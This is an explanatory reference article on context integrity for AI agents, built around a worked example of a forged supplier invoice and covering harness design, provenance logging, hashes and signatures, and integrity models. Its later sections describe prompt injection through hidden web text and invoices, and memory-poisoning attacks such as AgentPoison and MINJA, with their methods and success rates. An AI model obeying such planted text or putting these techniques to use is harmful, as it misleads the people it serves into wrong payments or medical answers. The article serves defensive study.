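# Context integrity for AI agents: checking that what the model reads is consistent and untampered

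## What an agent's context contains and who can write to it

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a large language model and performing the actions the model requests. Before each call, the program assembles a text called the context, which contains standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, the results of earlier actions, and sometimes notes from earlier sessions. The model has no information beyond this text and what it learned in training, so a false or altered passage can cause the agent to make a wrong payment or leak a password. Context integrity means, roughly, that each part of the context comes from where it appears to come from, that nobody has changed it outside the approved channels, and that the parts agree with each other.

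Many techniques for checking the integrity of an agent's context are older than language models. Cryptographers have been able to detect altered messages for decades, and security researchers have long tracked how untrusted data spreads through a program. Language models add a new problem because they receive instructions and information in the same form and can treat one as the other.

Definitions of "context" differ slightly in wording. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) uses "context" and "prompt" interchangeably for everything that a system sends to the model in a single call. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) define it as the sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) that goes into one run of the model. Under either definition, context is broader than a chat transcript because it also includes descriptions of the available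 tools and details such as the date and the name of the current folder.

### The agent loop

A language model can only produce text, so it cannot send an email or move money itself. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes how the model outputs a request and the surrounding system, which holds the credentials and the code, executes it. Engineers call this system the harness.

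*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles the context and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer for the user or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the context and sends the longer context back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer with no tool call, and a single user message can set off hundreds of rounds. Tirmazi and colleagues report the same basic design in most popular agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI.

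In a fictional example, a user asks an agent to pay Harlow Supplies' October invoice for 1,200 pounds. The agent has one tool that searches the user's email and another that makes payments. Its memory holds a note from an earlier session that lists Harlow's account number as ending in 4417. On the first call to the model, the context contains the standing instructions, the descriptions of the two tools, the note and the user's request. The model returns a call to the email tool. The harness runs the search and adds the invoice to the context, but the invoice lists a payment account ending in 9902. On the second call, the context therefore contains two different account numbers, and the model may propose a payment to either account, or stop and ask. If it proposes a payment, the harness can make it because it has the bank credentials.

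Nothing so far shows which number is right. Harlow may have changed banks. Someone may have sent a forged invoice or altered a genuine one. Or the invoice may be genuine and the note false, planted weeks ago. Both numbers are plausible from the text alone, which is all the model has.

### Who keeps the history

Many model interfaces store nothing between calls. Anthropic's *Working with messages*, a guide for developers, describes the company's interface as stateless, so the client, which for an agent is the harness, sends the full history with every request. The guide adds that earlier replies in the history need not have come from the model, and that developers may supply "synthetic assistant messages". The client therefore determines which turns are marked as the model's own. A bug in the harness could insert a reply the model never wrote, and so could anyone who can edit the files where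 the harness stores a session.

OpenAI's interface works the same way by default. OpenAI's *Conversation state* calls each request "independent and stateless", but developers can also store a conversation on OpenAI's servers or use an identifier to link a request to the previous response. According to Bolin, Codex does not use the identifier, partly to support customers who want OpenAI to retain none of their data. Server-side storage moves the record out of the client's files, but a client can still abandon a stored conversation and start a new one with a history it wrote itself. OpenAI also returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form, which the client sends back without being able to read it. Messages and tool results are sent as ordinary text.

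A Codex context normally grows only at the end, except when a long history is periodically shortened. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and when a setting changes mid-conversation, the harness adds a message instead of editing the old one. Bolin's reason for this design is that it lets the provider reuse earlier computation. It also helps integrity, because any other change to an earlier turn is an anomaly.

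### The segments and their writers

An agent's context is made up of segments, each of which comes from a single source, such as a user message, an email or a memory note. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, examined how 12 widely used harnesses put their segments together. They describe each source by its content, role and scope. The role is a priority rank. OpenAI's models use five roles, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. The scope is whether the source applies to one session, one project or everything the user does with the agent.

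OpenAI (2024) states, in an early specification of how its models should behave, that the application always sets these roles from outside the model. A role is therefore a label the harness assigns to a segment, and that label can be wrong about who wrote it.

| Segment | Immediate writer | Who else can shape it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The agent's vendor or developer | The user, where configuration files allow it |
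| User message | The user | Anyone whose text the user pastes in |
| Earlier model turns | The model | The client that stores and resends them |
| Tool results | The tool | Whoever wrote the email, web page or log that the tool fetched |
| Retrieved documents | The document's author | Anyone with write access to the collection |
| Memory | The user or the agent | Authors of whatever the agent took notes on |
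| Summaries | A model, on the harness's orders | Authors of everything in the history it condenses |
| Tool descriptors | The tool's developer | Whoever runs the server that supplies them |
| Environment metadata | The harness | Anyone who names a file or writes a commit message |

Most of the problems come from the last column. Environment metadata can contain outsiders' text, even though it looks like the harness's own work. The Claude Code version that Li and colleagues studied runs several commands when it launches in a code repository and places the output, including the five most recent commit messages, at system level. Anyone who wrote one of those messages has in effect added text to the highest-ranking part of the context. Across the 12 harnesses, Li and colleagues used an automated tool to find 282 sources through which outside text could gain a higher role or last longer than it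 otherwise would. This count doesn't measure how often attackers use these weak points.

Tool descriptors give the model each tool's name, description and argument schema. Some ship with the agent, and others come from outside services over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for describing a service's functions to a model. An MCP server can change its list of tools during a conversation, as Bolin notes, so the descriptors in the context may not be the ones the user looked at. Skills, which are short instruction files for particular jobs, work similarly. The harness loads each skill's name and description at the start and the full text only when the model asks for it.

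*ContextLeak* (2026) separates material that belongs to one task (the request, the history, the steps so far) from material that persists across tasks, such as memory, knowledge bases and tool descriptions, which is usually stored in files or databases until the agent needs it. A false item in this persistent material can do damage long after it arrives. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) traces such a case through the source code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. A stranger emails a harmless-sounding tip about a daily health check that includes a web address, and the agent condenses the email into a memory note. Days later the owner asks the agent to set up that health check. The agent creates a scheduled job that contacts the address, and the software treats the job as the owner's own order. Maloyan and Namiot established that the code permits most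 of this path and left measuring success rates to later work. The Harlow note could have the same origin, since the agent wrote "4417" but may have taken the number from a message someone else sent.

A model accepts only a limited number of tokens, so when a long session approaches the limit, the harness shortens the history, usually by having a model summarize it. This step is called compaction. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) reproduces a compaction prompt that tells the model its output "will REPLACE the entire conversation history" and forbids speculation and added information. The model may still do either. The summary then replaces the earlier history, and the next summary builds on it.

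A summary can contain errors even without an attacker. Tirmazi and colleagues placed 15,000 items in a context, ran Anthropic's compaction service on it, and told the service that the only later questions would be whether a given item was on the list. The answers afterwards were close to random guessing, and a control experiment traced the errors to the compaction. Few real tasks need exact recall of 15,000 items, but a detail such as an account number is useless unless it is preserved exactly. Codex shows users a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

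### One sequence of tokens

The harness stores segments as separate items in a list, each with its role. Before the model runs, the provider's server combines these items into one prompt and converts it into a sequence of tokens, which are numbers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model receives only this sequence, including the markers that separate one role from another, because a language model predicts the next token from a run of tokens and has no separate input for commands.

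Providers train their models to give higher roles more weight. This has an effect, but it is a learned tendency that nothing enforces. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how models internally represent the source of a passage and found that style counted for more than role markers. In its test on a web-browsing agent, plain injected commands mostly failed, but the same commands succeeded more than half the time when backed by text in the style of the model's own reasoning. Harnesses also write labels around segments, for example to show where a skill description begins and ends. These labels are weaker still because, as Li and colleagues point out, they are ordinary characters that an outsider can also type.

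In prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, an attacker places text in material the agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs and a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve it. This is indirect prompt injection, the form that matters most for agents, because the candidate has no direct access to the system and relies on it to pick up his document. David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the text to the database as a parameter, which the database engine never interprets as a command. Language models have no equivalent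 protection, and he doubts that anyone will find one. He advises assuming that the model can be confused and limiting what the system around it can do.

The Harlow email could do harm with just an account number, even without an injected command. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) distinguishes text that serves as evidence from text that has authority over an action. An agent may legitimately use a log file to learn which file failed a test, but the log should not determine which command the agent runs on a live database. Similarly, an emailed invoice is reasonable evidence that Harlow wants 1,200 pounds, but a poor authority on where to send the money. Whether the memory note is a better authority depends on its provenance, the record of where it came from and what influenced it. A harness can also keep this record outside the model's reach.

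### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

Cryptography can show whether a piece of text is the same text that somebody stored or sent. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short digest, and a changed input gives a different digest. Anyone can compute a digest without a key, including a forger, so a match shows that the text is unchanged only if the original digest was stored where the forger could not change it. A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a checksum that reveals both accidental and deliberate changes. The person who makes the code and the person who checks it must hold the same key, so a MAC cannot prove which of them wrote the message, according to TechTarget's *What is a message authentication code (MAC)?*. The common type, HMAC, builds the code from a hash function such as SHA-256. A digital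 signature uses a pair of keys. Only the signer holds the private key, but anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, so it shows the origin of the data as well as its integrity, according to NIST's *Digital signature*. A signature does not keep the content secret.

For the Harlow payment, comparing the memory note with a digest stored safely when the agent wrote it would show whether the note has changed since. A MAC under a key that only the harness holds would show that the note passed through the harness. If Harlow signed its invoices, the user's software could check that this one came from the holder of Harlow's private key. All three checks could succeed even if the agent copied the note from a fraudulent email and the invoice had a typing error in the account number.

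## What it means for a context to be consistent and untampered

A wrong account number can pass a hash check, an authentication code check and a signature check, because each tests only part of what people mean by integrity. Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (2007), a reference for writers of internet standards, separates three meanings. Data integrity means that the data has not been changed, destroyed or lost, whether by accident or without authorization. Source integrity means that the data is trustworthy because its sources and the procedures for handling it are trustworthy. Correctness integrity means that the information the data represents is accurate and consistent. Shirey tells writers to define this last term whenever they use it, because it is "neither well-known nor precisely defined".

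An agent's context needs a longer list of conditions because it is an ordered sequence the harness assembles from many sources, for one call, on behalf of one person. Published lists differ, and the seven conditions below are this reference's own grouping, which borrows from several of them.

The context is a sequence of segments, C = (s₁, …, sₙ). Outside the model, the harness keeps a log L of each segment's identifier, source, digest, version, and intended sessions and people. An assembly rule A determines which logged items go into the next call and in what order. The principal is the person or system the agent acts for.

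| Condition | Formal statement | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | Each tool result sⱼ shares a call identifier with exactly one call sᵢ, where i < j; no call has two results; the roles follow an allowed order | The context and the interface's rules |
| Attributed | source(sᵢ) is known for every i | A record made when the segment arrived |
| Unaltered | digest(sᵢ) equals the digest in L for that version of the item | Digests that an intruder cannot rewrite |
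| Complete and in order | The identifiers in C, in order, equal A(L) | The whole log and the assembly rule |
| Current | version(sᵢ) is the latest approved version in L | A record of the latest version that an intruder cannot roll back |
| Bound | scope(sᵢ) includes this session and this principal | Authenticated identities for both |
| Consistent | For every fact the action depends on, all segments that give a value give the same one, or an authorized rule or person has settled which value counts | The relevant facts, their values in each segment, and a rule for conflicts |

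Only the well-formedness check can work from the context alone. The other checks need information that the context does not contain, or that an attacker could have written into it.

### Breaking one condition at a time

In a sound version of the Harlow payment, the user asks the agent to pay the October invoice, and the invoice and the memory note both list the account ending in 4417. Small changes to this example break the conditions, usually one at a time.

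Suppose a search returns an invoice, and a bug in the harness logs it with the wrong call identifier. The invoice's text, source and position are correct, but the context is no longer well-formed, because the identifier refers to a call the model never made and the real search call has no result. This kind of failure is the easiest to find, but passing the check is only weak evidence that the context is untampered, because an attacker who forges a whole exchange can give it matching identifiers.

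The note might instead have no recorded source. The user moved it over from an older agent that kept no such records, and nobody has changed it since. The number may be right, but no one can tell whether the user typed it or the old agent copied it from an email. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give every input its own provenance and define a function that returns an input's source. They call this function an oracle because it specifies what a checker would have to know, whether or not anyone can build it perfectly. The agent's own notes are hard to trace because they may summarize a stranger's email, which is why Santos-Grueiro tracks what influenced a value as well as where its characters came from.

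Tampering can make a context look more consistent. In the original example, the two account numbers disagree, which is a warning sign. If an intruder edits the stored note to match the invoice's 9902, that sign disappears, and only a comparison with the note's earlier digest would reveal the edit. The harness must update that digest whenever the user makes a legitimate change to the note, or the check will raise false alarms. Shirey points out that a service of this kind can detect and report changes but cannot prevent them.

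Suppose the user sends a second message, "Hold this until Friday, I'm disputing the amount", and a fault drops it from the history. Every remaining segment is genuine and unaltered, but the agent pays at once. Shirey distinguishes this problem from damage to a single message, noting that a stream of messages also needs protection against insertion, deletion, reordering and delay. Numbering the messages helps, but a missing final message leaves no gap in the numbers, so the checker must get the correct total from another source. In *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026), each context carries a sequence number that only increases, and the system rejects a request whose number does not match.

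The assembly rule can also be hard to check, because many agents choose documents by similarity search, and the same search does not always return the same documents. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) ran 50 queries repeatedly over 1,060 synthetic documents. With one common search design, 80% of the queries returned different sets of documents from run to run. A checker cannot recompute A(L) when results vary, so the harness has to log what each search returned. It similarly has to log the summaries that compaction produces. A checker can use the log to confirm that a summary is the approved replacement for forty earlier turns, but not that the summary kept a detail such as the account number.

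A context can also be genuine but out of date. Harlow changed banks in September, and the user updated the note from 4417 to 6120. In October someone restores the agent's files from an August backup, which brings back the old note. The invoice specifies only "the usual account", so nothing contradicts that note, and its digest matches the one logged for that version. Sulpovar and colleagues describe a similar case in which a procurement agent approves a vendor under a risk threshold that the company has since revised, because the archived policy was in the same search index as the current one. Checking for this requires a reliable record of the latest version. An organization can keep such a record for its own notes and policies but not for Harlow's banking arrangements, so "current" here means only the latest version the organization has approved.

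Binding fails when a genuine item appears in the wrong place. Suppose two colleagues share an agent, and Harlow has a separate account for each of their departments. The harness looks up notes by supplier name without checking who owns them, and gives the user her colleague's note. A genuine "yes, pay it" from a conversation about another invoice would be worse, because it would look like approval for this one. Binding failures often accompany an incomplete or padded history, since a misplaced message is usually also an insertion. Here the failure occurs alone because the harness's own rule selected the note. *Protecting Context and Prompts* ties every context to a principal and rejects updates from anyone else. The identity has to come from a login or a key, because a line of text naming the user doesn't prove who they are.

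The example with 4417 in the note and 9902 in the invoice can meet all the other conditions and still be inconsistent. The consistency condition allows contradictions that an authorized rule or person has settled, because ordinary contexts often contain them. Users change their minds, and a file's contents differ before and after the agent edits it. A checker therefore needs to know which facts the next action depends on and which source takes precedence when two disagree. Account numbers are easy to compare once software has found them, but prose is harder. For example, "Harlow moved banks last spring" conflicts with "use the details on file" only if the file is older than the move.

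Sulpovar and colleagues list six properties for a store of company documents: provenance, version identity, integrity, deterministic selection, traceability and temporal consistency. They use "temporal consistency" to mean that anyone can reconstruct exactly which versions were current at an earlier date. Two approved policies could contradict each other without violating any of the six. Siu and colleagues instead judge actions, calling one secure if it serves the user's task, the task is authorized, the instructions came from authenticated sources, and information stayed within permitted boundaries. Their "execution context" also includes things the model may never read, such as the list of authenticated sources and a map of who may access what.

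"Contextual integrity" is a different idea, from work on privacy. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced the term to mean that a flow of information follows the norms of its setting, which govern who sends what, about whom, to whom and on what terms. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) uses the term in this sense and classifies prompt injection as a violation of such norms.

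### Clark and Wilson's model of 1987

The practice of writing down what must always be true of the data, and letting only approved procedures change it, comes from commercial computing. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented their integrity model in April 1987. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, which records a meeting about the paper that October, they argued that earlier security work had favoured the secrecy the defence establishment wanted over the integrity businesses needed. The report sums up their policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

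Clark and Wilson distinguish constrained data, which must obey the integrity rules, from unconstrained data, such as whatever a user types. An integrity verification procedure tests whether the constrained data is in a valid state. Only a transformation procedure may change that data, and somebody must first certify that the procedure always turns one valid state into another. Such a change is called a well-formed transaction. In double-entry bookkeeping, the standard example, each payment produces two matching entries, so the books balance before and after, and an auditor can test the balance at any time.

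The model relies on an argument by induction. Let V(D) mean that the data D is valid. If the data is valid at the start, and V(D) implies V(T(D)) for every certified procedure T, then the data remains valid after any number of changes, provided only certified procedures can write to it. The verification procedure confirms that the data is valid at the start and catches writes by anything else.

Much of this also applies to the harness. Adding a tool result to the history, saving a memory note and replacing a tool descriptor are ordinary software operations that programmers can restrict and test. A harness can block every other way of changing its stored state and run the checks from the table before each call to the model. The induction then works for everything the log records: sources, digests, order, versions and owners.

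When a language model rewrites text through compaction or note-taking, nobody can certify that it will turn every accurate history into an accurate summary. The harness can prove that a summary came from a particular set of turns, but not that it still contains the user's actual wishes.

Clark and Wilson's rule for unconstrained data is similarly hard to apply to text that a model reads. The rule requires a procedure that accepts such data to either convert each possible input into a valid item or reject it. A web form can follow this rule by accepting only eight digits as an account number. There is no comparable test for an email that the model is supposed to read, because almost any text is a possible email and its effect depends on its meaning. Software can still take one field from the email, validate it and allow it for one named use, which is called a typed release. An account number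 that passes the eight-digit check could still belong to the wrong person.

Clark and Wilson relied mainly on separation of duties to keep records matching the outside world, because they did not expect internal rules to guarantee it. If different people order the goods, record their arrival and approve the payment, a fictitious purchase requires collusion. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) adapts this to agents by giving a stored item authority only when at least two independent principals support it, through separate authenticated channels or administrative domains. Sulpovar and colleagues offer a mode in which no one may approve a document they wrote. Independence matters for a Harlow payment, where an invoice and a memory note that agree count as one source if the agent copied the note from an earlier email by the same sender.

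### Four properties of what the agent does

A sound context does not guarantee a sound action. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, ask when an agent's actions faithfully reflect what the user wanted. They compare the agent to a compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. A compiler is correct if the translation preserves the meaning of the code, and for one C compiler, CompCert, there is a mathematical proof of this. Qu and colleagues want a similar standard for agents. They trace the threats to two origins, untrusted data and untrusted tools, and derive four properties:

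- Tool integrity: each skill, plugin or script does only what its interface and documentation declare. An image generator that secretly reads the user's login keys violates it.
- Instruction integrity: every action has its cause in an instruction from an authenticated user. The user may delegate, for example by telling the agent to follow a recipe on a web page.
- Data flow integrity: data that moves from one tool call into another respects limits that depend on its origin. An agent that emails a bug report containing passwords from a settings file violates it.
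- Judgment integrity: hostile content does not distort the agent's decisions. A review agent violates it if it scores a paper more highly because the paper praises itself.

None of the 11 defences that Qu and colleagues compared fully provides all four. Judgment integrity is the furthest from being solved. Software can keep untrusted text from affecting the choice of tool, or track a value as it moves between calls, but a reviewer can't judge a paper without reading its text.

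Qu and colleagues give judgment integrity a formula. Let q be the user's request, d the untrusted data the agent must read, and J(q, d) the decision it reaches. Let δ be a change that an attacker makes to the data, and d ⊕ δ the data after the change. The change is task-irrelevant if it leaves "the ground-truth answer that a correct reasoner would produce" as it was. Judgment integrity requires that, for every task-irrelevant δ,

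J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

For the review agent, d is the paper, δ might be a sentence of self-praise, and J is the score. The sentence adds nothing to the paper's scientific contribution, so the score should stay the same.

The formula is a weaker requirement than accuracy. An agent that always gives the right answer satisfies it, because an irrelevant change to the data does not change the right answer. But so does an agent that accepts every paper, because its decision never changes.

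A developer can test the formula by taking a paper, adding a sentence known to be irrelevant, and comparing the model's scores for the two versions. A difference larger than the model's normal variation between runs shows a violation. Equal scores can't prove that the property holds, however many there are, because the property covers every possible irrelevant change.

A checker cannot make the comparison at run time. The agent receives one document and no clean copy, so the checker does not know whether there was an attack or what the attacker changed. It could delete a suspicious sentence and run the agent again. If the decision changes, either the sentence was manipulating the agent or it was a good reason for the decision. To tell these apart, the checker has to know whether the sentence affects the right answer, but if it knew the right answer, it would have little need for the agent's.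 Qu and colleagues accept that detectors and filters cannot guarantee the equation, and they call stronger mechanisms an open problem. They respond to the objection that the property is too vague to be useful by arguing that defining it at least exposes a gap that other definitions overlook.

The definition also leaves unclear what counts as the right answer, as the Harlow invoice shows. Let d be a genuine invoice listing account 4417, and let δ change the number to 9902. If the right answer is the account Harlow owns, the forger's edit does not affect it. The change is then task-irrelevant, and the agent must still pay 4417, which it can do only by consulting something other than the invoice. But if the right answer is whatever a careful reader would conclude from the documents supplied, the edit does affect it, and the formula permits a payment to 9902. Either reading is possible because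 the definition refers to both a ground truth and a correct reasoner.

### Whether the four properties are enough

Qu and colleagues argue that the four properties together are sufficient because they protect every stage of an agent's work. In their account, the agent at each step reasons about data, constructs an action or executes one. An attacker could corrupt the reasoning, which judgment integrity rules out. An attacker could also make the agent select the wrong action, which instruction integrity rules out, or fill in the wrong data, which data flow integrity rules out. Finally, a malicious component could misbehave during execution, which tool integrity rules out.

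The forged invoice is a good test of this argument. The user did ask for the payment, so instruction integrity holds. The payment tool does what its documentation describes. Data flow integrity helps only if someone has written a policy that forbids taking a payee's account number from an email. The examples Qu and colleagues give mostly concern secrets leaving the system, and 9902 is not a secret. The result then depends on how judgment integrity is read. If it refers to Harlow's real account, the agent has violated it and the sufficiency argument holds, but the property requires knowledge of the outside world. If it refers to the documents supplied, all four properties can hold while the forger receives the money.

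When the message about waiting until Friday is dropped, the payment still traces back to a genuine instruction from the authenticated user, the account number is right and the tool works correctly. The formula for judgment integrity does not catch the omission, because it varies only the untrusted data d and takes the request q as given. Qu and colleagues could answer that their wording also requires decisions to follow "user-aligned objectives", and that the user no longer wanted the payment made that day. That is a fair answer, but it relies on a broad phrase to detect a missing message, and a simple comparison with the log would do this better.

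The case analysis also covers one step at a time. Siu and colleagues observe that a violation at one step corrupts the context of later steps, so later actions can fail even if nothing else goes wrong. Protecting a whole task therefore requires every step to start from sound context, including history and memory. The seven conditions describe part of what "sound" means.

Qu and colleagues count only the results of attacks as failures, so their argument doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, such as a model misreading 4417 as 4471 and sending the money to the wrong place. That limit is reasonable for a theory of security, but it weakens the comparison with compilers, since a correct compiler preserves the program's meaning whether or not anyone is attacking it. The compiler also starts from code with an exact meaning, whereas "pay Harlow's October invoice" doesn't specify the account. Qu and colleagues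 present the four properties as an ideal for measuring defences, much as formal verification sets a standard that most software never reaches. The properties are more convincing as an ideal than as a complete definition of a safe agent.

### Integrity, truth and authority

Suppose Harlow signs its invoices, and a dishonest clerk there puts his own account number on the October invoice. The email comes from Harlow's server with a valid signature. It arrives unchanged, and the harness records the correct source. The user has never paid Harlow before, so no older note contradicts it. The context meets all seven conditions even though the account number is false.

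Better cryptography would not help, because the clerk's number is exactly what Harlow's system sent. Sulpovar and colleagues say their system does not defend against a similar case, in which a steward (the person responsible for a document) approves misinformation.

Content can also be true without having integrity. If a colleague who has no right to edit the memory file corrects a mistyped account number in it, the note becomes accurate but fails the check for alteration. The harness should still raise an alarm, because it cannot distinguish a helpful unauthorized edit from a malicious one.

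Now suppose the clerk leaves the account number alone and adds a sentence asking any AI system that reads the invoice to change the stored contact details for Harlow. This is a prompt injection inside an authentic, unaltered email. The integrity checks can confirm that the sentence came from Harlow, but not whether Harlow is allowed to give orders to the user's agent.

A ban on instructions in emails would be too crude, because the user may forward a colleague's message and ask the agent to do what it requests. Siu and colleagues give the example of a command to delete a particular file, which can be routine cleanup or the destruction of data depending on who gave it and why. Permission depends on how an action relates to its source and the user's wishes, so nobody can determine it from the text alone. Santos-Grueiro uses the term "authority laundering" for cases where information that should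 serve only as evidence ends up selecting or approving an action. Checking the format of the tool call does not prevent this, because software can confirm that the account field contains eight digits without establishing who was entitled to choose them. If the user's company lets only its finance office set payee accounts, a signed invoice with a new account number is a reason to ask that office.

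## Tampering through documents, tool results and stored memory

An outsider can get an agent to pay the wrong account by putting a false passage in an email, web page or file that the agent will fetch as part of its job, without breaking into anything. This is in-band tampering, because the passage arrives through the agent's normal inputs. Out-of-band tampering changes stored state, such as a memory file or an approved tool descriptor, without going through the agent's approved updates, and it requires access to where that state is kept.

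An in-band passage has to get through several stages before it does harm. Someone publishes or sends it, a search or tool call picks it up, a program converts the source into plain text, the harness inserts that text in the context, and the model acts on it. If each probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded, the chance that a published passage causes harm is

P(harm) = P(fetched) × P(survives extraction) × P(enters the context) × P(model acts on it).

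Published attack success rates usually cover only the later stages. A 90% rate at the last stage is less alarming if the agent would open the attacker's page only once in a thousand searches, although an attacker can easily publish many pages.

### From a web page to a decision

Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, from the security company Forcepoint, describes a hypothetical company whose assistant can browse the web and keeps notes between sessions. An attacker publishes a page about travel disruption, written to rank well in searches for emergency bookings. Its visible text is an ordinary weather warning. Hidden text near the bottom names a fake firm as the official emergency booking provider and includes an instruction for AI systems to remember this. The assistant opens the page during a search and saves the claim as a useful fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled, and the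 assistant recommends the fake firm.

The user could have looked at the same page and seen nothing wrong. A web page's code can tell the browser not to display a block of text. Language models handle this code poorly, so a separate program usually strips it out and passes on only the text. This removes the instruction to hide the block but keeps the block itself. The model then receives the weather warning and the false claim as plain text, with nothing to show which was hidden. PDFs can have the same problem, because white or microscopic lettering is still text in the file.

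An extraction program that returns hidden text is working correctly, since many pages hide text for legitimate reasons, such as in menus that open on a click. A harness could compare the extracted text with the text a browser displays and flag any difference as suspicious, but it would then have to handle the harmless menus it also flagged.

Faizan's scenario is hypothetical, and his small simulation of it contains no language model. The simulation saves text using fixed search patterns that match the attacker's phrases, and retrieves it by keyword matching. It shows how the claim can pass through the software, but not how often a real model would save it. Faizan also proposes a risk score for notes that would, among other things, hold back a new note if it contradicts an old one.

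### Instructions, false facts and biased presentation

The hidden text in this scenario contains both an injected instruction to remember the firm and a false claim that the firm is the official provider. The false claim could mislead the agent even without the instruction. The forged Harlow invoice contains a false fact but no instruction, so a filter that looks for commands would find nothing in it.

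A biased document can mislead an agent without stating anything false. Suppose a user asks the agent to compare three stationery suppliers, and one supplier's website accurately lists every late delivery by the other two but none of its own. The agent could catch a false account number by checking another source, but to catch this bias it would have to notice what the page leaves out. That is harder because all commercial pages leave something out.

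An agent may save an instruction to memory in a form that reads like a fact. For example, an instruction to recommend a firm may become a note that the firm is the approved provider. A planted fact can also work as an instruction. *MemoryGraft* (2025) studies agents that retrieve records of past successes and use them as guides to new tasks. If an attacker plants a false record of success, the agent may copy the method in it, even if the new request contains no command or special trigger phrase.

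### Poisoned retrieval

Many agents search a collection of documents or past tasks before they answer. The software converts each item into an embedding, a list of numbers designed to be similar for texts with similar meanings, and fetches the items whose embeddings are closest to the query's. A planted item must therefore resemble the victim's future query closely enough to be among the few items fetched, and then change the answer.

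*AgentPoison* (2024) describes an attack that plants a few worked examples in an agent's memory or document collection. Each example contains a valid query, a short trigger phrase and a harmful action, such as a sudden stop in a self-driving car. The attacker uses an optimization procedure to find trigger wording that makes the agent likely to retrieve the planted examples whenever the phrase appears in a query.

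This design assumes that the attacker can write to the collection directly and get the trigger into another person's query. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) drops both assumptions. In its attack, MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user who can only send queries and read the answers. The attack does require all users to share one memory bank, where the agent stores past queries and the reasoning it used to answer them. When a new query arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar records and follows them as examples.

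The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a false claim that A's data is now stored under patient B. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning and looks up B, and the harness saves the exchange. The attacker then sends more questions, each with less of the false claim. The agent keeps substituting B for A because it imitates its own saved records. Eventually, the memory bank contains a normal question about A followed by reasoning that substitutes B for A. When a clinician asks about patient A, the search may return this record, and the agent may answer with B's prescriptions.

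A record like this passes the obvious integrity checks because the model wrote the reasoning, the harness saved it through the approved procedure, and nobody has altered it since.

Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on three GPT-4 agents, which handled health records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions, and also ran the last two on GPT-4o. In each setup they tried nine pairs of a victim term and its replacement. For each pair they sent 10 or 15 attack queries, mixed at random with 30 or 50 harmless ones. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries planted a corrupted record, and 76.8% of later test questions about the victim term produced the attacker's reasoning. The second figure ranged from 57.0% on MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, to 98.9% for the GPT-4o shopping agent. In the health and shopping tests, performance on unrelated questions fell by less than two percentage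 points, so routine quality checks would probably not reveal the attack.

GPT-4o also screened the incoming queries. With a prompt that described this substitution, it caught 131 of 135 attack queries on MIMIC-III but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. With a general prompt about risky input, it caught 53 of the 135 shopping attacks, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on MIMIC-III, which would make the general prompt unusable in a hospital.

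### How much the MINJA figures depend on the setup

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, January 2026) found that the attack succeeded much less often when the memory already held correct records. The researchers tested it on a health-record agent with one pair of patients and 50 variants of the false explanation. They started with an empty memory, then used one with six earlier records, two of them about the victim. They also varied the number of records the agent retrieved for each question.

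| Initial memory | Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six earlier records | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six earlier records | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six earlier records | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

The last two rows used four attack queries instead of two, but that change alone made no significant difference. The pattern likely arises because correct records about the patient crowd out the planted ones when there are only three places to fill, while ten places leave room for both.

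Dong and colleagues had already seen part of this effect on MIMIC-III, where their attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as they raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100. It stayed above 80% on the other two datasets in that experiment. Sunil and colleagues set the attacker a harder test because they added correct records about the patient under attack, while the harmless queries in Dong and colleagues' experiment did not mention the victim.

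Neither study shows what would happen in a real hospital. Sunil and colleagues used a single patient pair and a single test question. Their agent also measured similarity by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, while Dong and colleagues used embeddings. Sunil and colleagues expect millions of existing records to make the attack very difficult, but their explanation depends on records about the same patient, and a new patient has none. Their injection figures are also hard to compare with those of Dong and colleagues, because they use "injection" to mean retrieval into the prompt when discussing GPT-4o-mini and acceptance into memory when discussing Llama.

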